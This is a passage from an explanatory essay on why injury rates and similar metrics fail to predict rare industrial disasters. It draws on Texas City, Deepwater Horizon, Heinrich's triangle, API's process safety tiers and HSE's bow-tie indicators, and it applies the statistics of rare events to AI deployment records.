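Transocean's injury rate, like BP's at Texas City, counted a death the same as an injury, so a disaster could barely change it. The potential severity score is harder to excuse. It was supposed to reflect how bad incidents could have been, yet it produced all of the remaining 67.4% in a year when one accident killed 11 people.

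If safety still had a weight of 20%, the committee's decision reduced the safety payout from 23% of an executive's target bonus to about 13.5%. After a public outcry, Transocean's chief executive apologised and the executives donated their safety bonuses to the families of the dead. The 2010 payout shows how little a catastrophe could affect the measures Transocean had chosen to reward, though it came after the blowout and so can't have helped to cause it.

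### A blowout rated as a medium risk

BP also had a risk register for the Macondo well, a list of possible problems and how serious they would be. The team could use it to rate effects on safety and the environment as well as on cost and schedule. The CSB found that the team considered only cost when it assessed a loss of control of the well. It rated the impact as "medium", meaning a loss of $1 million to $3 million.

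The team seems to have set this figure so low because it didn't have a blowout in mind. The CSB thinks the team was picturing a well that BP would have to abandon for a more ordinary reason, such as a stuck drill pipe. The register also listed uncertainty about the pressure in the rock, which could lead to a kick, but the team treated this as controllable and again rated the cost as medium. For risks at that level, BP's method called for further precautions only "where cost beneficial", and the team accepted the risk without proposing any.

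But in January 2010 others at BP identified blowouts as one of the two greatest major accident risks in its Gulf drilling business, on a scale that included the number of people who might die. BP had a process for studying such risks, which two of the blank lines on the scorecard were meant to track. BP classed the Deepwater Horizon as "high risk" but did not use the process to study it or any other contracted rig. The resulting plans to improve barriers applied only to rigs BP owned.

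BP was also still replacing its risk management system after Texas City. The new system reached Gulf drilling only in December 2009, and the Macondo team had prepared its risk register with an older method designed to make drilling more efficient. A draft BP review in January 2010 found that such registers often left out major hazards, but nobody revised the Macondo one.

In its assessment of the rig, last updated in 2004, Transocean did consider a blowout and called the consequences "extremely severe". It rated the likelihood low because the Deepwater Horizon had never had one. Under Transocean's method, that rating could rise to medium only after a blowout on that rig. The overall result was again a medium risk, and Transocean made no recommendations for reducing it.

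BP's register is some of the clearest evidence from either disaster that a company counted harm to the wrong victims. The team rated the risk only by its cost to BP, giving no separate weight to the workers on the rig or to people who made their living from the Gulf. But the team also had a stuck pipe in mind rather than a blowout, and that probably mattered more. A blowout would have cost BP far more than $3 million, so even a rating based only on money should have been much higher. If the team had also rated safety and the environment but had still been thinking of a stuck pipe, the risk would probably have looked just as acceptable.

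## Why do counts of small harms say little about rare disasters?

A manager reassured by a low injury rate can cite an old idea in industrial safety, that small and serious accidents occur in a steady ratio and have the same causes. If so, a company that prevents enough cuts and sprains will also prevent deaths, and perhaps explosions.

### Heinrich's triangle

The idea comes from Herbert Heinrich, an American pioneer of accident prevention whose main book first appeared in 1931. He estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 hurt nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers often draw these figures as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Heinrich also thought that accidents without injuries usually had the same main causes as major injuries.

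Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because the original data are lost. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, compared the four editions of Heinrich's book and found that the claim changed. In the first edition, all 330 accidents had the same cause. In the second they were similar, and by the third they also had to involve the same person. Heinrich reported no new data to explain the changes. Manuele gives the example of a builder who steps backwards through a hole in the tenth floor. By Heinrich's ratio, the builder would have a 10 in 11 chance of no injury.

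Heinrich's "major injury" was also much less serious than it sounds. It meant any case reported to an insurer or a state compensation official, and most were not even fractures. Manuele concludes that nearly every injury needing more than first aid would qualify. The top of the triangle is therefore roughly what the recordable injury rate counts. Even if the ratio were exactly right, it would link bruises to recordable injuries, but not to explosions. *Thinking about process safety indicators* cites the safety researcher Andrew Hale, who similarly argued that many people had misread the triangle as showing that minor accidents are precursors to major ones.

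Later researchers produced triangles from far more data. One analysis of 1,753,498 accidents found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses for every major injury. Hollnagel (2015), a safety researcher, calls the belief in such characteristic ratios a myth. Anyone who sorts a large number of accidents by severity will get a ratio, but it may change if a company prevents the less severe ones. If a warehouse replaces its box cutters with safer ones, its staff will cut themselves less often, but its forklifts will be as dangerous as before.

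### Do small accidents predict deaths?

American insurance claims suggest that the ratio does change. Manuele cites figures showing that injured workers made fewer claims of every size in 2003 than in 1999. The percentage fall in claims worth $10,000 to $50,000 was about a third as large as the fall in claims under $2,000, and for claims above $50,000 it was about a fifth as large. If the ratio were fixed, all of them would have fallen by the same percentage. The cost of a claim is an imperfect measure of how badly someone was hurt, and rising medical costs might explain part of the difference.

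The best evidence for the triangle comes from mining. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) studied 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012 to test whether a mine's accidents in one year predicted a death there the next year. Before any adjustment, every type of accident did. Large mines have more accidents of every kind because more people work there, so the researchers also adjusted for hours worked and for the other types of accident.

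| Each extra accident in one year | Change in the odds of a death the next year | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 times | 1.37 times |
| Injury causing lost or restricted days | 1.10 times | 1.01 times (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 times | 1.01 times (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 times | 1.02 times |

Disabling injuries and events without injury still predicted deaths after the adjustment. The two kinds of injury that no longer predicted deaths made up about 99% of the non-fatal injuries in the study. A rate that adds all injuries together would therefore consist almost entirely of these two kinds.

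The events without injury were also more serious than the name suggests. Mines had to report events such as fires, explosions and floods, and about three-quarters of the reported events without injury were falls of rock from the roof or the working face. A roof fall that misses everyone could easily have killed someone, so it makes sense that roof falls predict deaths better than sprained wrists do. Manuele makes a similar exception for frequent accidents that involve a powerful source of energy, such as heavy vehicles or live electricity.

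The severity of injuries mattered too. Mines where injuries had caused more than 100 lost or restricted days in a year had 2.69 times the odds of a death the next year, compared with mines where they had caused none. The odds for mines with 16 days or fewer were not significantly different.

Yorio and Moore conclude that mines should keep investigating smaller accidents, and that reducing them should reduce deaths by an unknown proportion. This is a reasonable reading, though the study didn't test whether smaller and fatal accidents had the same causes. A badly run mine might have more of both. The study also can't show whether small accidents predict disasters, because it treated a year with one death the same as a year with many, and very few mines had more than one death.

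### What about the sites that didn't explode?

Lessons drawn from Texas City and Deepwater Horizon may mislead, because investigators studied them because they exploded. Nobody holds a public inquiry into a refinery with a low injury rate that runs safely for 30 years. Suppose 1,000 sites with low injury rates have two explosions, and 1,000 sites with high rates have six. Inquiries into the two explosions at low-rate sites would each find an excellent injury rate, even though those sites were a third as likely to explode as the high-rate ones.

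Small harms and rare disasters could also plausibly be linked, because managers who are careful about ladders may be careful about pressure valves too. But a company has limited time and money, and may spend them on whatever it measures.

Settling this requires looking at sites that were not chosen because of a disaster. *Linking OII and RMP data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2008) did this by matching 1,086 sites across two sets of American records for 1996 to 2000. One set came from the EPA, which required sites holding large amounts of dangerous chemicals to file a report on their accidents even if they had had none. The other was OSHA's data on workplace injuries and illnesses.

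Sites that had serious chemical accidents had lower injury rates than other sites. They averaged 2.62 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers a year, compared with 3.46 at the other sites. An accident counted as serious if it caused a death, an evacuation, environmental damage or at least $100,000 of property damage, or if it made people shelter indoors.

Elliott and colleagues found no statistically significant link between injury rates and chemical accidents, in either direction, after adjusting for the chemical hazard at each site. They measured this hazard with a score that rose by one each time the amount of a chemical doubled above the EPA's reporting threshold. Without the adjustment, injuries could seem to protect against chemical accidents, because poultry plants, for example, hurt many workers but hold relatively few dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants do the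 opposite.

This partly answers the objection, because the sites weren't chosen for having exploded and a low injury rate still didn't predict fewer accidents. But only 53 sites had one of the more serious accidents, and only about three had a fatal one. With so few cases, the study could easily have missed a moderate link. Sites with more than 10 injuries per 100 workers a year may have had more chemical accidents that hurt people, though this could have been chance. A low injury rate is therefore not a good reason to relax about process safety, though a very high one may be a reason to worry.

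### How much of an injury rate is chance?

Injury rates aren't very reliable even as a measure of everyday safety, because most companies have too few injuries to distinguish a real change from chance. Hopkins makes the same point about leaks. If a site goes from one leak a year to two, the increase may be chance, but if it goes from 100 to 200, something has almost certainly got worse.

Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, compare an imaginary company that has 7 injuries in 980,000 hours with one that has 24 in 6 million hours. Their total recordable incident rates (TRIR, another name for the recordable injury rate) are 1.4 and 0.8. The true rates that reasonably fit these records range from 0.69 to 2.95 for the first company and from 0.54 to 1.19 for the second. These ranges overlap so much that the second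 company's lower rate may be due to luck.

The researchers also studied the monthly records of ten construction companies and concluded that the rate was "96-98% random", meaning that their best model predicted the observed rate in only 2% to 4% of trials. The model needed at least 100 months of past data to make reasonable predictions.

The percentage is easy to over-interpret. A rate can be hard to predict from its own past because safety really changed, not only because of luck. But a manager who receives a bonus because the rate fell from 1.4 to 1.2 in one year may well have been rewarded for chance.

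Hallowell and colleagues also found no link between the companies' injury rates and deaths. This evidence is limited because ten companies presumably had few deaths to analyse. But it is consistent with the mining study, where ordinary injuries did not help predict deaths once the researchers had adjusted for hours worked.

Companies still use the rate widely. In the American Society of Safety Professionals' podcast *Going Beyond TRIR to Measure and Improve Safety and Health Performance* (2026), Elif Erkal, from the same research group, was still arguing that the rate is an incomplete measure of safety.

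### What does a clean record prove?

Disasters are so much rarer than injuries that a company will usually have none to count. A record with no disasters is reassuring only if it is long enough. Suppose that disasters happen independently, at a constant average rate of r per year of operation. Over n years the company should expect rn disasters, and the chance of having none is e^(−rn).

To find out which rates a clean record makes unlikely, set that chance to 5%:

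e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n.

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the chance that the company would have had at least one disaster by now would be more than 95%. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the rate, and they call this shortcut the rule of three.

One deployment-year is one customer using an AI product for a year. After 10 deployment-years without a disaster, the upper bound is 3/10, or 0.3 disasters per deployment-year, so the record is still consistent with one disaster per deployment every three or four years. After 10,000 deployment-years without a disaster, the bound is 0.0003, or about one disaster per deployment every 3,300 years.

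The second figure looks very low because it is the rate for a single customer. If the company has 10,000 customers, one year without a disaster is still consistent with an average of three disasters a year across all of them (10,000 × 0.0003 = 3). Adding customers lowers the bound for each one, but only more years without a disaster can lower the bound for the total. The total matters more for third parties because any of those customers might harm them.

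By the same arithmetic, the Deepwater Horizon's lack of past blowouts was a weak reason for Transocean to rate the risk as low, since even ten years without a blowout would have left an upper bound of 0.3 a year. This bound is the highest rate that fits reasonably with the record. The real rate could have been far lower, but a company that believes this about its own rate needs other evidence, such as tests of its barriers.

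Clean injury records have the same problem. Suppose a rig's crew works 500,000 hours in a year without a recordable injury. The upper bound is 3 × 200,000 / 500,000, or 1.2, which is higher than Transocean's company-wide rate of 0.74 in 2010. If every crew had that average rate, about one in six would still have a perfect year. A record that executives visit a rig to celebrate may therefore be due to luck.

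### When one event outweighs all the others

Some kinds of harm have a heavy tail, which means that extreme events are rare but large enough to make up much of the total. The harm in a typical year can then be a very poor guide to the average over many years.

Suppose an organisation causes 1,000 units of small harm every year. It also has a 1 in 500 chance each year of a disaster that causes 1,000,000 units. The disaster adds 2,000 units a year on average, so the total expected harm is 3,000 units a year.

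The table shows two cases in which the organisation halves its small harms. The chance of disaster also halves in the first case but doubles in the second.

| | Harm recorded in a year without a disaster | Yearly chance of disaster | Expected harm per year | Chance of ten years without a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 3,000 | 98% |
| Disaster risk halves | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,500 | 99% |
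| Disaster risk doubles | 500 | 1 in 250 | 4,500 | 96% |

In a year without a disaster, the organisation records 500 units of harm whether its disaster risk has halved or doubled, although its expected harm is three times as high if the risk has doubled. After ten years it will probably not have had a disaster, and managers will have a decade of figures showing that recorded harm fell by half.

By the rule of three, the organisation would have to wait through 750 years without a disaster to show that its yearly risk was below 1 in 250. Even if the chance of disaster rose by only a quarter, from 1 in 500 to 1 in 400, the extra 500 units of expected harm would cancel out everything saved on small harms.

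Expected harm is hard to estimate because it depends on the probability of a disaster. An organisation that has never had the disaster can't work out from its own record whether the chance is 1 in 500 or 1 in 250, so any figure it gives will rely on judgement. But if it reports only the small harms, it is in effect treating the chance as zero or assuming that the chance always rises and falls with them. The mining and chemical studies give little support for the second assumption, at least for ordinary injuries.

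Small harms can become less common while the risk of disaster grows. This might happen if an organisation moves money from inspecting pipes to preventing falls. Similarly, a company might find that an AI agent is making fewer mistakes, and so let it work on more important systems with less supervision. The company would have fewer small errors to record, but any serious error could do much more damage.

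### When the system keeps changing

All of these calculations assume that the risk stays constant. Hallowell and colleagues make that assumption about construction work, but they point out that most companies change their management, safety programmes and even their business models during the many years it takes to get a precise injury rate. By then, the rate no longer describes the company as it is.

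AI systems can change much faster than a construction company. A developer may replace a model after a few months, and a deployer can connect a system to new tools or give it to a different group of users in an afternoon. Even if nobody changes the system, the risk can rise because people find new ways to misuse it and share them.

Suppose a company has 10,000 deployment-years without a disaster on an old model and 100 on its replacement. If only the new model's record counts, the upper bound rises 100-fold, from 0.0003 to 0.03. The company could fairly object that the two models are similar, so the old record should count for something. If each year with the old model counts as a tenth of a year with the new one, the company has the equivalent of 1,100 deployment-years and the bound is about 0.0027, which is still nine times the original 0.0003.

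Nobody knows whether a tenth is the right fraction, and it probably differs from one kind of harm to another. The old model's record might be a good guide to how often the new one gives customers a wrong price, but it could be almost worthless for judging whether the new one can help someone carry out an attack that the old one couldn't have helped with.

If a developer replaces its model every six months and counts only the current version's record, it would need to run 3,000 deployments at once for those six months without a disaster to show that the yearly risk from each was below 1 in 500. That record would still be consistent with an average of six disasters a year across all 3,000 deployments, and the developer would have to start counting again when it replaced the model.

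## What did the oil and chemical industries measure instead, and did it work?

After the Texas City explosion, the CSB asked the United Steelworkers union and the American Petroleum Institute (API), the main trade association of the American oil and gas industry, to write a standard together for measuring process safety. The union walked out in August 2009 in protest at managers' large majority on the drafting committee. API published the standard, Recommended Practice 754, in April 2010, the month of the Macondo blowout. According to API (2026), companies around the world have adopted it, and a fourth edition came out in August 2026.

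Britain's Health and Safety Executive had already published a different method in 2006. Both methods address BP's mistake at Texas City by directing managers' attention to leaks, faulty alarms and late repairs instead of cuts and falls. It is less clear how well they cover harm to neighbours, or whether they prevent accidents.

### The four tiers

API's standard has four tiers, with the most serious events at the top.

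| Tier | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases that are large or have serious consequences | The Texas City explosion |
| 2 | Smaller releases | A leak of 60 kg of flammable gas that doesn't ignite |
| 3 | Challenges to barriers that stop short of a Tier 1 or 2 release | A relief valve opens because the pressure is too high |
| 4 | Upkeep of the safety system | The share of safety repairs finished on time |

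The Texas City start-ups in which liquid rose above the level gauge would have belonged in Tier 3, and the refinery's overdue inspections in Tier 4. Companies can publish their Tier 1 and 2 figures, but under the standard, Tiers 3 and 4 are meant for internal use because their measures differ from site to site.

A release counts as Tier 1 or 2 if it meets any of several tests. The table lists the main tests from API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022), which follows the third edition. The fourth edition adjusts the cost thresholds for inflation and refines how companies assess fires, explosions and leaks.

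| Consequence of the release | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to an employee or contractor | Death, or an injury causing days away from work | Any recordable injury |
| Harm to a third party | Death or hospital admission | No test |
| Official order for the community to evacuate or shelter | Any order, even a precautionary one | No test |
| Damage from fire or explosion | $100,000 or more | $2,500 or more |
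| Flammable gas released outdoors in an hour | 500 kg or more | 50 kg or more |
| Most toxic class of material released outdoors in an hour | 5 kg or more | 0.5 kg or more |

Companies turn the counts into rates per 200,000 hours worked, as they do with injuries. The rates include contractors' hours and injuries, which matters because contractors can make up half of a refinery's workforce.

### How the standard treats neighbours

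The test for community orders is probably the standard's best feature for third parties. It puts a release in Tier 1 even if nobody outside the plant is hurt, so a company's figures can show a danger to the neighbourhood before anyone there is harmed. The order that kept 43,000 people indoors at Texas City would have been enough by itself to put that accident in Tier 1.

Such orders still happen. NRDC's *Fires, explosions, and other serious incidents (including HF near-miss events)* (2026), a list the environmental group attached to a lawsuit, includes two incidents from 2026 in which nearby residents had to shelter in place. In March an explosion at a refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, shook homes several miles away, and in June a fire at a refinery in Trainer, Pennsylvania, injured at least three people.

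Under the injury tests, an injury to a third party must be more serious than an injury to a worker to count. Suppose a small steam leak burns a worker and a delivery driver, whom API classes as a third party. Both are treated at a clinic and go back to work the next day. The worker's burn puts the leak in Tier 2. If the steam had burned only the driver, the leak would count in neither tier unless it met one of the other tests.

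For deaths, the severity score gives more weight to third parties than to workers. Companies have had to calculate this score for each Tier 1 event since the third edition. The death of one worker scores 9 points, while the death of one third party scores 27, as does an evacuation of more than 48 hours. Companies add up the points from different categories. API says it doesn't intend a higher score to mean that an event is "worse", but the score at least makes harm to outsiders prominent.

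The score is less useful for comparing disasters, because each category has a maximum of 27 points. Two worker deaths score 27, as would the 15 deaths at Texas City, and the death of one neighbour scores the same as the deaths of 500.

The rate also doesn't account for how many people live near the plant, so a refinery in a desert and one beside a school could have the same rate. API based the rate on hours worked at the plant because companies already had that data and the other options it considered, such as the amount of oil processed, didn't work as well across different kinds of plant. Hours worked are a reasonable basis for comparing how well companies run their plants, but someone assessing the danger to a town also needs to know how many people a release could reach.

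### Choosing indicators from a bow-tie

The British method, published as HSG254, starts from the barriers at a particular site. Many companies identify these with a bow-tie diagram. The middle of the diagram shows the moment when the company loses control of a hazard, such as when petrol escapes from a tank. Possible causes fan out to the left and possible consequences to the right. The barriers on the left are meant to prevent the escape, and those on the right are meant to limit the harm.

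The company then chooses two indicators for each critical control. The leading indicator shows whether staff are doing the work that keeps the control effective, and the lagging indicator shows whether the control is achieving its purpose. HSE calls this "dual assurance". A fuel depot next to a housing estate could use the following pairs.

| Barrier | Leading indicator | Lagging indicator |
|---|---|---|
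| Operator stops filling the tank in time | Share of deliveries with a written filling plan | Times the petrol rose above its normal limit |
| Automatic shut-off | Share of tests done on schedule | Times the shut-off failed when needed |
| Wall around the tank | Share of drain valves found closed at inspections | Spills that got past the wall |
| Siren and evacuation plan | Share of nearby homes that heard the siren in a drill | Minutes taken to warn residents of a real spill |

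The two numbers are more informative together. If staff test the shut-off on schedule and it still fails, the test is probably checking the wrong thing. If they skip half the tests and it has never failed, the depot may have been lucky. The last row also shows why a company should measure both sides of the bow-tie. The first three barriers protect workers and residents, but a company that measured only those could miss that nobody on the estate can hear the siren.

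*The Use of Process Safety Performance Indicators to Ensure the Effective Management* (Travers, Beckett and Carter, 2008) explains how HSE wanted companies to apply the method. A lagging indicator should pick up the smallest detectable sign that a control is failing, long before anything leaks, which gives managers more data and more warning. Each indicator should also have a limit beyond which staff must report it to someone senior enough to act. Texas City had many bad figures in 2004 but no such rule to make executives deal with them.

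The method works less well for barriers that staff almost never use, such as the Deepwater Horizon's emergency system for cutting the drill pipe. These barriers produce almost no lagging data, so the company has to rely on tests.

### What to count when leaks are too rare

Hopkins combines the two approaches. He thinks a site or company with enough leaks to calculate a meaningful rate should concentrate on reducing them, and one with too few should measure precursors and the performance of its barriers instead.

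For offshore drilling, where counts of leaks had given BP no warning of a blowout, he proposed that the regulator require four indicators:

- the number of kicks
- how long crews take to respond to a kick
- the number of cementing failures
- the number of gas alarms

The list includes cement because nearly half the blowouts in the Gulf of Mexico between 1992 and 2006 began with a cementing failure. Two cementing failures had already occurred higher up the Macondo well before the one that led to the disaster. The list also includes gas alarms because gas from drilling is a separate hazard.

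Some rigs have too few kicks for a count to be useful. For these, Hopkins suggests measuring the causes of kicks, such as drilling mud that is too light to hold back the oil and gas. He also mentions a more speculative idea from Norwegian researchers, which is to track whether a well is late or over budget, since crews under pressure may take more risks.

By 2011 BP was tracking several new indicators for drilling, including kicks, overdue repairs to critical equipment and permissions to depart from its engineering rules. A large number of permissions could mean that the rules are impractical or that staff are avoiding them to save money. Hopkins noted that BP hadn't made clear how it would use these figures, for example whether they would affect anyone's performance agreement.

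Norway collects reports of accident precursors from its whole offshore industry. In Hopkins's summary, companies report ten kinds of event, including leaks, well kicks, structural damage and ships on a collision course with a platform. A ship that passes safely does no harm, but counting such ships shows how often the platform depends on someone noticing in time. The regulator's risk-level project, RNNP, combines these reports with statistical, engineering and human-factors models. According to CSB (2012), the record of a public hearing on safety indicators, the regulator and industry use the results to update standards and decide what to study.

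Combining reports from a whole country eases the problem of small numbers, but the national trend can improve while one badly run platform gets worse.

### Have serious releases become less common?

Fifteen years of figures from American refineries show an improvement that has since stopped. The table gives API's average rates for three five-year periods.

| Period | Tier 1 events per 200,000 hours | Tier 2 events per 200,000 hours |
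|---|---|---|
| 2011–2015 | 0.0882 | 0.2215 |
| 2016–2020 | 0.0606 | 0.1624 |
| 2021–2025 | 0.0655 | 0.1605 |

The Tier 1 rate fell by about 31% between the first two periods and then rose by 8%, a rise small enough to be chance. Over the whole series it fell by 26%. API reports a 33% fall, but it measures from the average of 2011 and 2012 alone, and 2011 was by far the worst year.

The definitions changed too. CCPS notes that the second edition of the standard revised the thresholds for both tiers in April 2016. The Tier 1 rate fell from 0.0952 in 2015 to 0.0548 in 2016. The revision may explain little of this fall, because some refineries may have taken longer to adopt the new definitions and the rate rose to 0.0716 in 2017. Even so, nearly all the improvement in the table comes between a period mostly under the old thresholds and one mostly under the new ones.

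The industry sometimes describes its progress more favourably. AFPM's *Health & Safety*, from the trade association for American refiners and petrochemical makers, says that Tier 1 rates have halved in a decade. In AFPM's figures for refining, the rate fell by 56% from 2011 to 2022 but by only 31% from 2012 to 2022.

A falling rate also doesn't necessarily mean fewer accidents. Petrochemical plants reported 68 Tier 1 events to AFPM in 2011 and 72 in 2022, but their rate fell by 43% because the hours worked nearly doubled. Hours rose partly because more plants took part, so we can't tell from these figures whether accidents across the industry rose or fell. But people who live near several plants care about how many releases there are, and they can't work that out from the rate alone.

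Even if releases have become rarer, the worst accidents may not have. The latest edition of *100 largest losses in the hydrocarbon industry 1974*, a list by the insurance broker Marsh that now runs to the end of 2025, has one new entry, compared with 14 in the previous edition. The two counts are not directly comparable, because some of the 14 were older accidents that Marsh had added late. The new entry, a fire at a California refinery in February 2025, ranks tenth.

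That year's Tier 1 rate was the third lowest in API's series. In October 2025 alone, Marsh also recorded a major fire at another California refinery, an explosion at a Texas refinery, a fire at a Texas chemical plant and an ammonia leak in Kansas. A disaster adds only one to a national count of 77 events, so a year with a low Tier 1 rate can still include a very costly accident.

Marsh's list ranks accidents by property damage and leaves out injuries, deaths and liability claims, so an accident that poisoned a town but barely damaged the plant might not appear. Deaths among oil and gas workers also suggest that the problem remains. JPT's *Report presents complex safety picture as fatalities rise but fatality rate dips* says that explosions, fires and burns caused 41% of the 32 deaths that an international producers' association recorded in 2024.

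None of this shows how much the standard helped. Refineries may have become safer because of new equipment, closer inspection or the shock of Texas City. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare similar sites with and without the indicators, but almost every large American refinery takes part in API's survey.

### Too few events to judge one refinery

At the 2012 hearing, the CSB's director of recommendations, Manuel Gomez, welcomed the standard but argued that most sites would have too few Tier 1 and 2 events to learn much from them. A statistician the agency hired found that at many sites with 500 to 1,000 workers, the yearly rate would have to double before anyone could be confident that it had changed.

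The figures for 2025 suggest that he was right. The 92 refineries in API's survey had 77 Tier 1 events, an average of less than one each. A refinery with the national average risk and 1,000 workers who each work 2,000 hours a year should expect 2,000,000 / 200,000 × 0.0574 ≈ 0.57 Tier 1 events a year, and has a 56% chance of having none. If its risk doubled, it would still have a 32% chance of having none.

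Adding Tier 2 events helps, but not enough. The same refinery would average about two events a year across the two tiers. If the risk of both doubled, about one refinery in four would still have two or fewer events that year and so appear no worse than average.

Tiers 3 and 4 provide far more data, but Gomez objected that the standard leaves each site to define them. He compared this to school grades, where an A at one company might be a C minus at another. A regulator therefore can't use the figures to find the worst site in the country, though a manager can still use them to follow one site over time.

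Standard definitions would also have a drawback. The European Commission's *Process Safety Performance Indicators*, which grew out of a workshop for inspectors, says government agencies generally shouldn't set a site's indicators because each site has its own hazards. The best compromise may be to standardise a few measures that apply to nearly every site, such as overdue inspections of critical equipment, and let each site choose the rest.

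Gomez also thought the standard's weak rules on public reporting would leave outsiders poorly informed. API's annual report gives only national totals, so residents can't use it to look up a nearby refinery.

Those residents had no seat on the drafting committee either. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) records that the agency closed its request as met by an acceptable alternative, but notes that the committee still lacked community leaders, regulators and environmental groups, although API had invited a wide range of people to join. There is no proof that a more varied committee would have written different rules, but a neighbour might well have asked why Tier 2 counts burns to workers but not to passers-by.

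### Do the lower tiers predict accidents?

The argument for measuring Tiers 3 and 4 is that problems there come before problems in Tiers 1 and 2. AIChE (2016), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, calls a good set of indicators a "crystal ball" and says that a rise in minor events might mean a more serious one is imminent.

This argument resembles Heinrich's triangle but is much stronger, because a relief valve that keeps opening is responding to the same pressure that could burst a vessel, whereas a sprained wrist has little to do with an explosion. The mining study gives some indirect support, since it found that rock falls that injured nobody helped predict deaths.

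There is little direct evidence on whether process safety indicators work. Gomez told the 2012 hearing that he knew of no rigorous published study showing that one indicator was better than another, though he said the companies had the data to do such a study. *Correlating Process Safety Leading Indicators with Performance* (Forest, 2012) set out statistical tests that a site could use to check whether its near misses and safety-system activations correlated with its incidents.

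Seven years later, *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?* (Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues, 2019) still found little empirical research on the subject. If the bow-tie is right, problems with barriers on the left should lead to more accidents on the right, but the paper concluded that nobody had yet demonstrated this link between leading and lagging indicators.

Some of the best data concern staff surveys, which companies can use as a Tier 4 measure. In *Extending the empirical evidence for process safety climate*, Payne, Véchot and Ashraf (2023) surveyed 748 people at an oil and gas company in the Middle East in 2018 and early 2019. The questions, many of them from the Baker Panel's survey of BP, covered topics such as maintenance backlogs and whether bypassing safety equipment was tolerated on site. They then compared departments' answers with their safety records for 2009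 to 2020, which included 940 process safety events.

Departments that had more events in 2010, 2011 and 2013 gave better answers in 2018. The researchers think those departments had improved after their earlier problems. If so, the survey reflected the effects of past events instead of predicting future ones. A more general survey of safety attitudes had no significant link with either injuries or process safety events.

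An earlier study was more encouraging. According to Payne and colleagues, more than 7,700 employees at 62 sites of a chemical company answered a process safety survey in 2007, and the results were related to events in the year after as well as the year before. But some questions had no link with incidents. The study covered process safety events in general, so it can't show that a survey would predict a disaster.

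Testing an indicator is hard partly because acting on its warnings can prevent the accidents it predicts. Suppose a site notices that its relief valves are opening more often and repairs the cause. Its records may then show a bad Tier 3 figure followed by a year without accidents. If many sites do this, researchers may find no link between Tier 3 and Tier 1 even though the indicator is helping to prevent accidents. They could account for this by recording which sites acted on the warning and comparing them with those that didn't.

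The lack of proof is therefore a weak reason to stop measuring barriers. A company doesn't need a statistical study to know that it should repair a broken high-level alarm. But it should be cautious about treating a good overall score on Tiers 3 and 4 as evidence that a disaster has become less likely.

### How companies can improve the numbers without improving safety

Hopkins warns that once an indicator affects people's pay, they first try to manage the indicator. The simplest way is to discourage reporting, but they can also reclassify events as less serious. The European Commission's report likewise warns that staff may stop reporting injuries when rewards depend on the figures.

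API's thresholds leave some room for this. A leak of 510 kg of flammable gas is in Tier 1 and a leak of 490 kg is in Tier 2, but engineers usually have to estimate the weight. The 500 kg threshold applies to the amount released in any one hour, so a leak of 900 kg spread evenly over two hours belongs in Tier 2 unless it meets another Tier 1 test. CCPS closes one loophole by telling companies to assume that a leak lasted an hour if they can't determine its duration.

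Tier 4 measures may be even easier to improve on paper. A manager can close an action item without fixing the problem properly, or send everyone on a course that nobody understands. Travers and colleagues recommend measuring the share of staff who do the task safely when observed, instead of the share who have been trained. Observing staff takes more work, but the results are much harder to fake.

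Automatic records are another protection. Rig instruments already record the data needed to time a crew's response to a kick. Some companies told the CSB that their computers send every alarm straight to a database, so an operator can't keep an alarm out of the figures by not reporting it. Someone still has to look at the data, and managers at Texas City failed to look at the start-up records.

HSE's experience suggests that companies benefit from choosing indicators as well as from tracking them. Travers and colleagues reported that informal feedback from companies was very positive, and that much of the benefit came while staff were working out which barriers they relied on and where those were weak. A manager can't get that benefit by adjusting the figures afterwards. The feedback isn't strong evidence, though, because it was informal and the companies had chosen to take part.

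Figures can also improve without anyone cheating. When prices rise and a cost threshold stays the same, smaller and smaller fires qualify for Tier 1. The fourth edition sensibly corrects for this, but some fires that would have counted under the third edition no longer will. If the Tier 1 rate falls when refineries adopt the new thresholds, nobody will be able to tell whether refineries have become safer until API recalculates earlier years using those thresholds.

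## How does harm to third parties drop out of a company's risk accounts?

API's standard puts a chemical release in its top tier if officials order the neighbours to stay indoors, whatever the release costs the company. But companies' broader accounts of their risks, such as risk registers, board reports and investor filings, mainly track what could go wrong for the company itself. They often include harm to outsiders only as a cost to the company, so they can leave out harm that the company doesn't expect to pay for.

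### Whose objectives are at risk?

ISO 31000, a widely used risk management standard from the International Organization for Standardization, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards, in which risk depends on the probability and severity of harm to people. COSO, an American framework popular with accountants and auditors, is close to ISO 31000 in treating risk as the possibility that events will affect a company's strategy and business objectives.

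Suppose a delivery company uses AI to plan its routes, and the software saves time by sending vans past a primary school. If the company's only objectives are low costs and punctual deliveries, the danger to the children counts as a risk only because an accident might lead to a lawsuit or a delay. Under Guide 51's definition, the danger counts even if it would never affect the company.

ISO 31000 allows a company to make public safety one of its objectives. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), which compares such standards with AI developers' own safety policies, notes that ISO 31000 covers possible impacts on individuals, communities and vulnerable groups. But the company chooses its own objectives, and one that leaves out harm to third parties can still follow the standard's definition of risk.

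Standards written for AI name outsiders more clearly.

| Standard | Who or what is at risk |
|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | The organisation's objectives, whatever they are |
| COSO | The organisation's strategy and business objectives |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | People |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | People, organisations and ecosystems |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 42005 | Individuals, groups and societies, through an impact assessment |

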